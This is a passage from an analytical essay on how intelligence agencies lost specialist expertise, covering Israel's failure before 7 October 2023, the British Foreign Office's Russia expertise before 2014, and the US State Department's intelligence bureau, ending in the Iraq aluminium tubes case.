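Israeli military intelligence obtained and translated Hamas's attack plan, which was about 40 pages long, and code-named it "Jericho Wall". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, reports that the plan described drones disabling cameras and communications before fighters attacked kibbutzim and military bases on a sabbath or Jewish holiday. The attack on 7 October followed the plan almost exactly.

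Accounts differ on when Hamas's invasion plan reached Israeli intelligence. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, citing the army's own inquiry, gives 2018, while JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* gives 2022. The two dates may refer to different versions. Either way, the army had more than a year to consider the plan. In May 2022, officers briefed the heads of military intelligence and of Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border. Two months later, the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, the force stationed on that border, told senior leaders that such an invasion was the gravest threat the army faced in defending the country.

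The army did very little with the plan. Its Operations Directorate held only two discussions of it in 2022, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff on 7 October, first heard of the document two weeks after the war began, even though he had previously run both military intelligence and Southern Command.

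The analyst who connected the plan to events on the ground was a career non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known publicly only by an initial that English-language reports give as V or W. She had specialised in Hamas for years. On 6 July 2023 she sent colleagues a message headed "Death in the kibbutz, at any cost". In it, according to the Hebrew news report *התריעה לפני 7 באוקטובר* (Kempinski, 2026), she described a long exercise that two companies of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, had held in late May with jeeps and motorcycles while senior Hamas figures watched. The fighters practised shooting down aircraft, seized a mock kibbutz and raised flags over its synagogue and offices. They also drilled an attack on a military base, with orders to kill the soldiers there.

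She compared information gathered over a long period with what Hamas was then doing, and concluded that the group was preparing a much wider attack than any the army had planned for. "They are training, with large forces, for a big event," she wrote. Several colleagues agreed. A current language model with access to both the plan and the exercise reports might also have spotted the match, but somebody would still have had to believe its warning.

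Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer on 7 October, told her that the scenario was "completely imaginary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* (2026). She contacted the division's commanders again at the end of September, more alarmed than before. Amidror replied that a raid was unlikely and put off discussing it until after Sukkot, a week-long Jewish festival that ended on 6 October.

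Unit 8200 also produced a report called "Detailed End-to-End Raid Training", which described drills for storming an army post and a plan to take 200 to 250 hostages. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) gives two accounts of what went wrong. Junior officials in the unit say that they flagged the report to senior officers, who ignored it. Army sources told the Israeli broadcaster Kan that the unit drew no clear conclusions and did not send the report to the highest ranks. In this second account, a junior officer in the Gaza Division found the document on 1 October, understood its importance and discussed it only with other juniors. This would be expected if the culture of warning had decayed, but junior officers in most armies hesitate to alert generals.

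Warnings also came from outside Unit 8200. Young women soldiers monitoring border cameras reported that Palestinians in Nukhba uniforms were training almost daily. A Gaza source of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, warned of an attack soon after Yom Kippur. Managers did not pass the report on because they expected confirmation if the plan were real.

### Missing expertise and overruled expertise

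V's case meets most of the conditions for an independent check. She had the evidence, the skill to read it and three months to persuade people, but she lacked the standing for her dissent to influence decisions. Hanauer and Connell accordingly put most of the blame on politicians and generals, who assumed that Hamas wanted to govern Gaza quietly and could not mount a large attack, and who rejected reports that contradicted this. The two researchers judge that Israel could probably have prevented or greatly contained the conflict by properly analysing, sharing and acting on the warnings it already had.

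If they are right, adding fifty Arabists to Unit 8200 would mainly have produced more warnings for the same officers to reject. They also describe causes with no obvious link to technology, such as a rigid military hierarchy and a habit of undervaluing women's work. They wrote before the army finished its inquiries and relied heavily on press reports, but the later disclosures about V and Amidror fit their account well.

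The army's inquiries, released in February 2025, put more weight on missing knowledge. PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* reports that the army published only a summary, so outsiders have to rely on that and on journalists' accounts of briefings. The English version, quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), describes a decades-long misunderstanding of Hamas. According to Zitun, investigators found gaps in military intelligence's grasp of Hamas's culture and language, and a preference for harmony over debate. Shlomi Binder, who took over military intelligence after the attack, concluded that "the deep understanding of the enemy eroded". He also said that nobody had done adequate military research on Hamas, even though Israel classed it as a military force.

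Press accounts of those inquiries do not mention AI as a cause. The investigators called the surprise a classic intelligence failure and compared it with Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. Both of those failures happened long before intelligence analysis could be automated.

According to Zitun, an inquiry concluded that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". This is hard to reconcile with the at least ten warning signs in the preceding two years that the same article mentions. The investigators may have meant that nobody knew the date, and V did not know it either. Harding, a former CIA analyst, thinks that waiting for notice of an "imminent planned invasion" sets a standard no intelligence service could meet. The army has since changed its tone, and on 4 October 2026 Eyal Zamir, Halevi's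 successor as chief of staff, gave V a certificate of appreciation at a ceremony on the lessons of the attack and praised her intellectual courage.

The 1973 war is a rough comparison, because Israel had the same kind of institution then but no AI. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, quotes Uri Bar-Joseph, a leading scholar of the 1973 intelligence failure. In 1973, Bar-Joseph says, many people inside military intelligence warned of the danger and its chief ignored them. In 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. A service that had lost many of its specialists might well look like this, with a few people who knew Hamas well and many colleagues who could not judge whether those few were right. Bar-Joseph blames conformity. Both explanations could be true, since people who know little about a subject have little choice but to agree with the prevailing view.

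Another explanation for the thin coverage of Gaza is that Israel's leaders ranked Iran, Hezbollah (the Lebanese armed movement) and violence in the West Bank above Hamas. In 2021 intelligence officials cut the number of Unit 8200 staff working on Gaza and stopped collecting intelligence there at night and at weekends. The unit also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios, which officers considered a waste of effort, and the army closed the team that monitored public sources such as social media. An agency without AI could have made the same choices, but confidence in technology may have made these choices feel safer, since the border had a costly barrier full of sensors.

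The evidence suggests that the immediate failure had more to do with overruling experts than with lacking them. Military intelligence had the plan on file, and V, a specialist, had recognised the rehearsal. But a lack of expertise elsewhere helps to explain why it was so easy to dismiss her. By its own account, the army had too few people who knew Hamas well, and it needed them in its research offices and the Gaza Division as well as among those who listened to intercepts. An intelligence officer who knew Hamas as well as V did might still have disagreed with her, but would have found it harder to call the scenario imaginary.

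Technology played a part, but how large a part is unknown. The reports describe cuts to expert posts and a loss of status for the people who remained, but contain much less about whether analysts' own skills faded. Harding quotes an earlier newspaper report in which officials said Israel's electronic spies had forgotten "how to do basic intelligence functions", but nobody appears to have tested them. The army could clear up much of this by publishing how many Arabists worked on Gaza in each year from 2013 to 2023, and how often junior analysts briefed senior commanders directly before and after 2021.

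### Rebuilding since 2025

In July 2025 Binder ordered that all Intelligence Directorate personnel be trained in Islamic studies, and half of them in Arabic, by the end of 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported. The order covers Unit 8200's cyber specialists, whose jobs had never required either subject. Research staff must become proficient in Arabic during their basic training. In the longer term the army wants every intelligence officer at brigade and division level to be fluent.

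That last aim may be the most important, because the officer who turned V away held a division-level post. Some Arabic may make a programmer in Tel Aviv a little more careful with a translation tool, but an intelligence officer in the Gaza Division who can read the intercepts himself would add another independent check between an analyst and the generals.

A senior officer quoted in JNS's *IDF overhauls Arabic, Islamic training after Oct. 7 failures* said the directorate had not been good enough in culture, language and Islam. He said courses would not turn soldiers into people who had grown up in an Arab village, but could "instill in them doubt and deep observation". An analyst with two years of Arabic cannot match a native speaker, but may know enough to ask for a second opinion.

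The order also revived Tel-M, a section that had promoted Arabic and Middle Eastern studies in Israeli schools. The army had closed it to save money six years earlier, in about 2019, and Arabic teaching then declined significantly. This was before Sariel took command, so budget cuts had damaged the supply of young Arabists before his reforms could affect it. Tel-M now belongs to Unit 8200, which reportedly cut its own Arabic specialists. Pupils who start Arabic at twelve because of Tel-M will not work in intelligence until the 2030s.

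New courses cover the Arabic of Iraq and of the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen. Intelligence staff had struggled to understand Houthi conversations, partly because the speakers were often chewing qat, a mild stimulant leaf that blurs speech. Speech-to-text software would probably have the same difficulty. The army recruited teachers from the communities concerned.

Military intelligence does much of its language teaching at its own school, where recruits take 25-week courses before they begin their service. These are shorter than the Arabic courses of some other governments. According to Ynetnews' *'Machines can't replace people'*, the school has 80 teaching staff and about 100 young recruits learning Farsi, Iran's main language. Teachers sometimes use newly intercepted conversations, which keeps the material current and exposes students to slang. The school's commander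 said that the Gaza war had shown that technology could not replace people in language work, and that the army planned to recruit more people for it in the coming years.

Unit 8200 has also been looking for more Arabic-speaking analysts, including some to evaluate and criticise its AI systems, according to three sources in the original investigation cited by Ynetnews. Of all the changes, this recruitment comes closest to restoring an independent check on AI. The check will work only if those analysts see the original recordings and have the authority to stop a faulty system, and no public evidence shows whether they do.

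In mid-2025 The Japan Times described the overall plan as relying less on technology and building a body of spies and analysts who knew the dialects and radical Islamic doctrine. The reforms that became public in July 2026 differed in part from this plan. *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that the army doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and set up forward intelligence centres alongside fighting troops. Combat brigades also received their own specialists in human sources, imagery, intercepts and public material (Ben Kimon, *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield*, 2026). New technical systems shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it.

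These changes should help a commander during a battle, but they would have done little for V, who needed to persuade people that a battle was coming. Officials in the directorate seem to recognise this. They told reporters that better technology would not be enough, and that preventing the next failure required humility and a willingness to listen to junior soldiers.

Zamir took a different approach to the same weakness in October 2026. The army will now base its readiness on what an enemy can do rather than on assessments of what the enemy intends, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says* (2026). It has more than doubled the forces assigned to readiness and reserve roles. This is meant to guard against its own analysts being wrong about Hamas or anyone else. Keeping soldiers ready for attacks that may never come is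 expensive, and the army still has to correctly judge what the enemy can do, which Israeli officers also underestimated in 2023.

The army has also changed who gets rewarded. It released Amidror from service in September 2026, and V received her certificate the following month. Zamir told the assembled commanders that the army must not allow critical thinking to be suppressed. Most warnings of war turn out to be wrong, so junior analysts will learn more about their standing from how the army treats a colleague who raises a false alarm than from its praise for one who was right.

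The latest measure is a programme in Islamic studies that the Shin Bet's director, David Zini, was preparing in October 2026. The headline of Walla's Hebrew news report *על רקע תחקירי 7 באוקטובר* calls it a school. It will combine teaching with research and bring in outside lecturers as well as current and former officials. The agency already had a respected Arabic institute, which sometimes trains soldiers too, but Shin Bet managers still set aside their own source's warning in 2023. Good Arabic teaching did not prevent that failure, which may be why the new programme concentrates on religion and ideology.

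### Whether the army is meeting its targets

As of early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, the army does not appear to have published how many people have completed either kind of training. Public reports of the July reforms concern battlefield intelligence and do not include a count. The army has confirmed the order and the courses exist, but it is unknown whether the army will reach its targets of 100% for Islamic studies and 50% for Arabic.

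Even if it does, the figures will be a poor measure of expertise. The published targets count people who have received training but set no level they must reach. A cyber specialist who attended a few lectures on Islam and an analyst who studied it for a year would presumably both count towards the 100%. A more useful measure would be the number of research officers who can listen to an unfamiliar recording from Gaza and explain, without software, what the speakers mean. The army could test this every year and publish the trend without revealing anything about its sources.

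It would also have to keep the people it trains. V was a career soldier with years of experience of one enemy, whereas many of Unit 8200's recruits are conscripts who leave for civilian jobs when their service ends. The Shin Bet has a similar problem. The Jerusalem Post reports that its working conditions have deteriorated over the past decade, and that Zini is trying to improve them while setting up the new programme.

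## The British Foreign Office's loss of Russia expertise

The British Foreign Office lost many of its Russia specialists after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, because successive governments had more urgent uses for the money. Unlike Israel's Unit 8200, which reportedly cut its Arabists while hiring engineers, the Foreign Office had no new technology to take the specialists' place.

The loss attracted little public attention until 2014. In late 2013 Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, backed out of an association agreement with the European Union under pressure from Russia. He fled to Russia after months of protests in Kyiv, and Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March 2014. Russian troops and weapons then began crossing into eastern Ukraine. Parliament spent much of the next three years asking why the British government had been so surprised.

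### How the expertise went

Most of the staff numbers come from witnesses before parliamentary committees, often outsiders describing teams they knew. Derek Averre, a Russia scholar at the University of Birmingham, gave the most detailed account in the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2016). He said the Eastern Research Group, the Foreign Office's own analysts for the region, had five or six people covering the twelve former Soviet countries outside the Baltic states. Averre called that number "laughable", though he admired the analysts, who he said stayed for years and knew Russia as well as academics did.

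The Ministry of Defence had lost even more of its Russia expertise. Averre had visited its defence economics department two or three years earlier and met a man who had worked there for 25 years. When he joined, about two dozen people studied the Soviet arms industry and the economy behind it. By the time Averre visited, the man was the only one still doing so full time, and he had since retired.

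In 2010, the Ministry of Defence also closed the Advanced Research and Assessment Group, a Defence Academy unit that researched Russia. Rory Stewart, who chaired the Commons Defence Committee in 2014 and 2015, listed the closure among several losses in Civil Service World's *UK lacks capacity to effectively tackle Russian threat*. He said that "we sacked our Ukraine desk officer" and that defence intelligence had reduced its Russian analysis.

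Andrew Monaghan of Chatham House, a London research institute, told MPs that the remaining funding had favoured the study of civil society and democracy. Few people in government knew the Russian economy well, and fewer knew the armed forces. He knew of only a handful of real experts on Russia's security system.

Language teaching also suffered. The Foreign Office closed its in-house language centre in 2007 and relied on outside teachers for the next six years.

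The career structure gave diplomats little reason to specialise. In a Lords debate in March 2015, Lord Tugendhat said he had learned that the head of the Russia desk had sometimes changed almost every year, and that at least one recent holder spoke no Russian (Hansard, *Tuesday 24th March 2015*, 2015). The full Russian course then lasted at least eleven months, about as long as some people spent running the desk.

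Baroness Anelay, the Foreign Office minister who replied, said that the ministry had upgraded senior posts after the Ukraine crisis and so had to change the people in them. That explains some of the turnover in 2014, but hardly a pattern over several years. She also said that the ministry did not choose its directors mainly for their languages, because in London it needed leadership and policy skills. She has a point, since a fluent Russian speaker may manage people badly and a good manager can rely on experts. But the ministry still needs to have those experts, and the manager needs to recognise when they are right.

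Anelay gave two other reasons for the decline. Officials who had dealt with the Soviet Union were retiring, and the ministry had moved resources "through necessity" to the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa. With British troops fighting in Afghanistan, few ministers would have chosen otherwise. Together, the retirements and the shift in resources left nobody to train the next generation. In the terms used earlier, the ministry lost posts and gave specialists little status, but nothing suggests that the remaining analysts had become worse at their jobs.

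Parliament had noticed part of the problem well before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In 2007 the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee said it was not assured that the Foreign Office was thinking through the implications of Russia's more assertive foreign policy.

### The Lords inquiry and the Foreign Office's reply

On 20 February 2015 a House of Lords committee chaired by Tugendhat published a nine-month inquiry into the European Union's relations with Russia. It found that the Foreign Office had lost expertise and analytical capacity on Russia and its region, and that Britain and other member states had been unable to interpret events on the ground. UK Parliament's *EU-Russia report into Ukraine crisis published* (2015) quotes Tugendhat as saying that the lack of capacity "effectively led to a catastrophic misreading of the mood" before the Ukraine crisis. The Moscow Times' *EU and Britain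 sleepwalked into Ukraine crisis, British lawmakers say* (2015) quotes the committee as finding "a strong element of 'sleepwalking'" among governments that were taken by surprise.

Its best-known witness on languages, Sir Tony Brenton, ambassador in Moscow from 2004 to 2008, said that a loss of language skills had harmed British diplomacy towards Russia and elsewhere. He said that after the annexation there was "quite a lot of complaint in Whitehall" that the Foreign Office could not give the advice the government needed. He called this a change from his own time there, though former ambassadors tend to remember their own era fondly. Figures from a separate Commons inquiry support him on languages. The Independent reported that people who spoke Russian to the required standard held only 27% of the posts that called for it, compared with 38% for all languages.

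The figures are not enough to establish the newspaper's further claim that Britain was in the dark about the annexation because its diplomats could not understand Russian. A diplomat who falls short of the required level may still be able to read a speech by Vladimir Putin, and embassies employ translators. Poor Russian does make it harder to pick up the tone of a conversation or follow an argument on television. Over several years that may matter a great deal, even if it does not explain any particular mistake.

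The Foreign Office immediately rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson said that no one could have predicted the scale of Russia's intervention, the New Statesman reported, citing the BBC. Anelay repeated this defence in the Lords a month later. She said the government had known that Moscow disliked the association agreement and had considered military action a possible response, but only "at the extreme end" of the range. She added that Putin had since confirmed that the sudden collapse of Yanukovych's government triggered the decision to annex Crimea, so Moscow had decided in days rather than weeks.

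### What specialists could have foreseen

The Foreign Office has a good case on timing and scale. If Putin decided within days, even an excellent Russia team in London could not have reported the decision in January. Labour's opposition speaker conceded in the same debate that very few analysts had foreseen the annexation (Hansard, *EU and Russia (EUC Report) Debate*, 2015). Sir Andrew Wood, another former ambassador to Moscow, agreed with the committee but said the rest of Europe and the United States had misread the crisis too (*UK guilty of 'catastrophic misreading' of Ukraine crisis, Lords report claims*, preserved by News Sniffer). The United States has far more intelligence analysts than Britain, so a shortage of British ones cannot be the whole explanation.

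The ministry's case is much weaker on the direction of Russian policy. In September 2014 Neil Crompton, its deputy political director, told the Lords committee that before the crisis officials had largely regarded Putin as a partner and had expected "some economic pressure on Ukraine". The conventional wisdom had been that Russia saw NATO expansion as a threat to its existence but worried less about the European Union. Crompton said the crisis had shown that Moscow regarded the Union's growing influence as a very serious threat, and that officials were "still trying to absorb that lesson" (Select Committee on the European Union, *The EU and Russia*, 2014).

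This is hard to reconcile with Anelay's claim six months later that the government had been well aware of Russia's hostility. Crompton's account is probably more reliable, since he gave it before the committee published its criticism and it reflected badly on his ministry. Brenton had told the same committee that Moscow had been clear from the start that it wanted Ukraine to have no route into NATO, and that it saw EU membership as such a route. He thought there had been a lack of simple thinking about how the Russians would react. Russia had also fought a war with Georgia in 2008, so the use of force against a neighbour was clearly possible.

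Crompton argued, however, that the agreement itself did not set off the intervention, because Russian forces moved only after the political crisis that followed Yanukovych's refusal to sign it. This helps the ministry's case, since even a specialist who understood Moscow's view of the agreement perfectly might have failed to foresee the uprising.

But such a specialist could have warned ministers in December 2013 that if Yanukovych fell, Crimea was the place to watch. That warning would have been useful even without a date. Jonathan Eyal of RUSI, a London defence institute, said that only a handful of people knew what Crimea meant to Russia historically and emotionally (RUSI's *British expertise on Russia has 'disintegrated' since Cold War MPs warn* (2017)). Russia also kept a large naval base there on a lease that Yanukovych had extended. At the September hearing Lord Lamont asked whether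 Yanukovych's fall had made Moscow fear for the base. Crompton replied that Russia could have pursued the matter by diplomacy, which was true but did not address what Russia was likely to do.

The evidence therefore supports the Lords on the loss of expertise and the misreading of Russia's attitude, but the Foreign Office on the speed and scale of what followed. Tugendhat's stronger claim, that lost capacity led to the misreading, is plausible but unproven, partly because the specialists who remained may not have been heard.

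Monaghan told the Defence Committee that experts did brief officials on what was going to happen, but that their advice hit "a glass ceiling". He said senior people assumed that Russia wanted to be a democracy and a partner, even when the Russians said otherwise. He called this mirror-imaging, the habit of expecting a foreign government to reason like one's own. Ian Bond of the Centre for European Reform wrote that it was not clear whether the research analysts' views reached ministers when they differed from those of generalist officials in policy departments.

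If Monaghan and Bond were right, the Foreign Office might have dismissed warnings from ten more analysts in 2013, much as a superior dismissed the warning from V, the Israeli specialist, as imaginary. The files could settle this by showing what the Eastern Research Group wrote about Ukraine in the autumn of 2013 and how far up the ministry its papers went.

### "Withered" and "disintegrated"

Two Commons committees later made the same complaint. The House of Commons Defence Committee (2016) concluded that Britain's Russia expertise had "withered on the vine". The analyst Bobo Lo, a witness, said that Japan's foreign ministry had about 200 Russia specialists, while the Foreign Office was "lucky if they have 10". Both numbers appear to be estimates, and he did not define "specialist". The defence secretary said that his ministry had about 40 full-time staff working directly on Russia. The committee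 replied that it did not know how expert they were or how long they had worked on Russia.

When the committee's MPs visited Moscow, the British embassy had filled only one of its four posts for defence attachés, the officers who deal with the host country's armed forces. Russia was restricting visas in response to sanctions, but the ministry had also struggled to find suitable people.

In March 2017 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee published its own report, *The United Kingdom's relations with Russia* (2017), and the press ran headlines saying that the ministry's Russia expertise had "disintegrated". Civil Service World's *FCO's Russian expertise has "disintegrated", MPs warn* (2017) attributes the word to a statement by the committee's chairman, Crispin Blunt, at the launch. The report's chapter on resources uses milder language. It refers to "reduced capacity" and calls on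 the ministry to invest in analysis again, recruit and train specialists, and explain how their work would influence policy.

The three critical reports, published within two years, overlap, so they are weaker confirmation than three independent reports would be. Monaghan gave evidence to both Commons committees, and the 2017 report cites the two earlier ones in support. Most of the witnesses also came from the small community of Russia scholars and retired diplomats, who have an interest in governments valuing Russia expertise. However, the ministry never produced figures showing that its research group was larger than Averre said. Its written evidence of May 2016 called the group "formidable" but did not give its size.

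The MPs also saw how little ministers could know about Russia. They asked Sir Alan Duncan, the minister responsible for Russia, what Moscow wanted from Britain. "Maybe respect?" he answered, adding that he was not deeply immersed in Russian thinking. He turned to Sir Tim Barrow, a former ambassador to Moscow, who was sitting beside him. A generalist deferring to an expert is roughly how the system should work. But Duncan was also responsible for the rest of Europe, the Americas and NATO, and he would not have had Barrow next to him every day.

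### The repair

The Foreign Office began rebuilding its Russia expertise before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. It opened a new language centre in September 2013, six years after closing the old one. By November 2014 about 800 civil servants had taken courses there, and roughly a tenth of them had studied Russian. The ministry also lengthened its minimum Russian course from 11 to 14 months.

After Russia annexed Crimea, the Foreign Office added 13 people to the directorate dealing with Ukraine and Russia. Crompton described this as a 25% increase, so the directorate must have had only about 50 staff before the crisis.

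Anelay told the Lords that the number of Russian speakers posted to Russia and the former Soviet Union had risen from 43 to 56 since 2010. That is a 30% increase, and in its 2016 evidence the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, as the ministry was then called, reported a 30% rise in Russian-speaker "positions". Anelay's figures therefore almost certainly count posts meant for Russian speakers, whether or not the people in them spoke Russian. If the 27% attainment rate applied to all 56 posts, about 15 were held by someone who met the standard.

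The ministry's main step to rebuild its expertise was a cadre of officials who worked on eastern Europe and central Asia. Anelay announced in March 2015 that the ministry would launch the cadre that week and that it already had 400 members. The ministry could not have recruited and trained 400 experts before the launch, so it must have listed people it already employed. In May 2016 it again said that the cadre "already" had 400 members. The directorate had about 65 staff by then, which suggests that most members worked in embassies or elsewhere in government.

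A desk officer facing a crisis in Georgia could still use such a list to find a colleague who had served in Tbilisi in 2008. The ministry also wanted the cadre to show staff that Russian expertise could be "a rewarding career anchor", which suggests that many of them doubted it. The House of Commons Defence Committee welcomed the idea but called the number with deep knowledge and fluent Russian "debatable". It asked how long cadre members had worked on Russia. Their average years of service on the region would have been far more informative than the size of the cadre.

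The ministry could not fix the supply of recruits by itself. Baroness Coussins, a member of the Lords committee, told the House that the number of students starting degrees in Russian and east European studies had fallen by 51% in ten years. Only 14 British universities still offered Russian as a single honours degree. Entries for Russian at A-level, the main school-leaving exam, had nearly tripled in twenty years to almost 1,200, but much of the growth came from native speakers at private schools, many of them not British. Between 1% and 2% of state schools taught the language. Britain had trained large numbers of Russian linguists in military schools during the Cold War, but by 2015 the ministry was trying to rebuild its expertise from a much smaller pool of linguists.

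The Foreign Office's efforts to rebuild its expertise are better documented than their results. The 2016 submission lists posts and course lengths but gives no new attainment rate to compare with the 27%. In October 2018 the foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, promised to double the number of diplomats who spoke the local language in their posts, from 500 to 1,000. The target covered all languages, and it suggests he thought the ministry still needed to improve a great deal.

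### The warnings of 2022

Britain did much better before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 22 January 2022 the Foreign Office accused Moscow of planning to install a pro-Russian government in Kyiv, and named a former Ukrainian MP it said Russia was considering as leader. On 17 February, a week before Russian forces attacked, the Ministry of Defence published a map of possible invasion routes.

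Britain's warning in 2022 is weak evidence for the value of its rebuilt expertise, because the crises of 2014 and 2022 posed very different problems. In 2014 Putin apparently decided within days. Before the 2022 invasion he spent months massing well over 100,000 troops on Ukraine's borders, where commercial satellites could photograph them, and Britain had access to secret American intelligence on his plans. An agency with good sources and few Russia scholars could have given the same warning.

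The French case suggests that expertise can even mislead. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much and that Moscow had other options. The French were right about the cost, and their argument about what Russia ought to do was reasonable, but Putin invaded anyway.

Some British specialists saw the danger years before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In April 2018 Brenton and Wood gave evidence together to the House of Lords Select Committee on International Relations and disagreed about almost everything. Brenton wanted the West to seek a bargain with Moscow over eastern Europe, which Wood thought would betray Ukraine. But Brenton warned that trying to bring Georgia or Ukraine into NATO could lead to another war, and Wood said that going further into Ukraine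 would be foolish for Putin but that "the temptation is there". Wood explained that Putin believed Ukrainians were really Russians, acted on instinct, and had no proper system around him for debating options. The warnings recorded in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2018) held up well, but both men had learned about Russia long before the Foreign Office began rebuilding its expertise.

Wood also mentioned that Ukrainian resistance had surprised Putin in 2014. In February 2022 it also surprised many Western officials, who had expected Kyiv to fall within days. Satellite photographs could show where the tanks were, but judging how Ukrainians would fight, or how badly the Russian army would supply itself, required knowledge of both countries. If the repair had fully restored Britain's expertise, it should have shown in these judgments. The accurate warnings seem to have come mainly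 from successful secret collection, helped by ministers' willingness to believe the intelligence. Better knowledge of Russia may have helped officials interpret the reports, but the public record does not show how much.

### Staff cuts since 2025

The Foreign Office, which absorbed Britain's aid department in 2020, is shrinking again. In 2025 its most senior official, Sir Oliver Robbins, told MPs that he expected to cut the UK-based workforce by between 15% and 25%. That range covers the whole ministry and does not show how many research analysts, language teachers or Russian speakers will go. Small teams are the most exposed, because a research group of six that is cut by a fifth loses about one person, who may be the only one following the Russian army. If the ministry relies on voluntary departures, people with rare languages may leave first.

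The war in Europe gives managers good reason to protect the Russia team. Expertise on countries that seem as unimportant now as Russia did in the 1990s is probably at greater risk. A missing specialist left a visible gap then, but AI analysis could now hide such a gap.

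## The State Department's intelligence bureau and the staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) is much smaller than the CIA, but it has been right on some important questions when the CIA was wrong. Its analysts often stay with one country or subject for decades, far longer than the British diplomats who ran the Foreign Office's Russia desk. In July 2025 the department laid off about 1,350 staff, including several of INR's most experienced analysts.

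### A bureau of about 300 people

In The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, Ellen McCarthy, then head of INR, put its staff at roughly 300, about 200 of them all-source analysts. Only the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency do the same kind of work. All three contribute to the President's Daily Brief, the secret summary the president receives each morning.

In *How the Secretary of State Degraded his Own Intelligence Agency*, former analyst Abramson (2026) writes that when he joined INR in 2005, he had a doctorate in anthropology, knew Russian and Uzbek, and had spent long periods in Russia and Central Asia. He covered Central Asia for 12 years and Russian foreign policy for eight. He calls this a typical profile.

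Because INR is small, each analyst usually covers a subject alone. When one leaves, the bureau may lose its only expert on that subject. The CIA can move people to a crisis from elsewhere, but INR has no analysts to spare. An analyst working alone also has no colleague who knows the subject well enough to disagree, so a mistaken view could last for years.

### Vietnam, Ukraine and the bureau's mistakes

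INR's reputation for dissent goes back to the Vietnam War. In October 1963 its analysts concluded, correctly, from the military's own statistics that the war in South Vietnam had been going worse since July. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, objected to diplomats issuing military appraisals, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, agreed to consult the Pentagon before circulating any more. INR later doubted, also correctly, that bombing would break North Vietnam's will to fight, but the bombing went ahead.

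The bureau also got things wrong. In August 1964 the US government reported two North Vietnamese attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress responded by authorising force, but the second attack never happened. According to the National Security Archive's *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War*, INR's later study of its wartime work still accepted the report of a second attack, although others already doubted it.

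Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most American agencies expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Press reports in May 2022 credited INR with a more accurate view of how well Ukraine would resist, but its view did not change the wider forecast. Abramson also says that INR played a key role in the warnings that Russia would invade. Those warnings are weaker evidence of what specialists add, because much larger agencies also gave them, supported by satellite photographs and secret sources.

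INR's admirers usually cite Vietnam, Iraq and Ukraine, but a bureau that dissents often will sometimes be right by luck. Nobody appears to have published a count of all its dissents and how they turned out. Such a count would need to include the times INR should have dissented and did not. For example, the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, a joint assessment by the American agencies, wrongly stated that Iraq had biological weapons, and neither INR nor any other agency registered a significant dissent on that subject. INR did dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme, and its argument is unusually well documented.

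### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. UN sanctions banned Iraq from importing them for any purpose. On 10 April the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear weapons and enrichment experts, replied the next day that a different use was more likely. By 9 May its analysts had found that Iraq had previously bought similar tubes for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

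The technical argument depended on how a gas centrifuge works. The centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and the lighter uranium-235, which a bomb needs, collects nearer the middle. One machine separates very little, so a plant links thousands of them in a cascade and runs them continuously for years. A good rotor is light, strong and almost perfectly balanced.

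The stress in the wall of a thin spinning tube equals the metal's density multiplied by the square of the wall's speed. Thickness does not affect this stress, because a thicker wall is stronger but also proportionately heavier. A thick rotor therefore cannot spin faster than a thin one, and it is harder to support. The walls of the Iraqi tubes were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium rotors. Energy Department analysts calculated that this would triple the rotor's weight and the energy of its spin, and that Iraq would need a major research effort to cope.

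The CIA argued that the tubes matched a 1950s design by Gernot Zippe, a centrifuge pioneer. When critics pointed out that the tubes were too long and thick for that design, CIA analysts noted that those dimensions resembled an older one by the American physicist Jesse Beams, which nobody had used in a working cascade. Levi (2004), in *Technical Difficulties*, compared this to finding something with a child's weight and an adult's height and concluding that it must be human.

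| | Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Closest Zippe rotor | Beams rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | about 900 mm |
| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm |
| Alloy | 7075-T6 | 7075-T6 | a different aluminium alloy | a different aluminium alloy |

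Iraq could have machined the walls down to a millimetre. But the CIA also relied on the precise dimensions and smooth inner surface that Iraq had specified. Machining would have removed that surface, so Iraq would have had no reason to ask for it.

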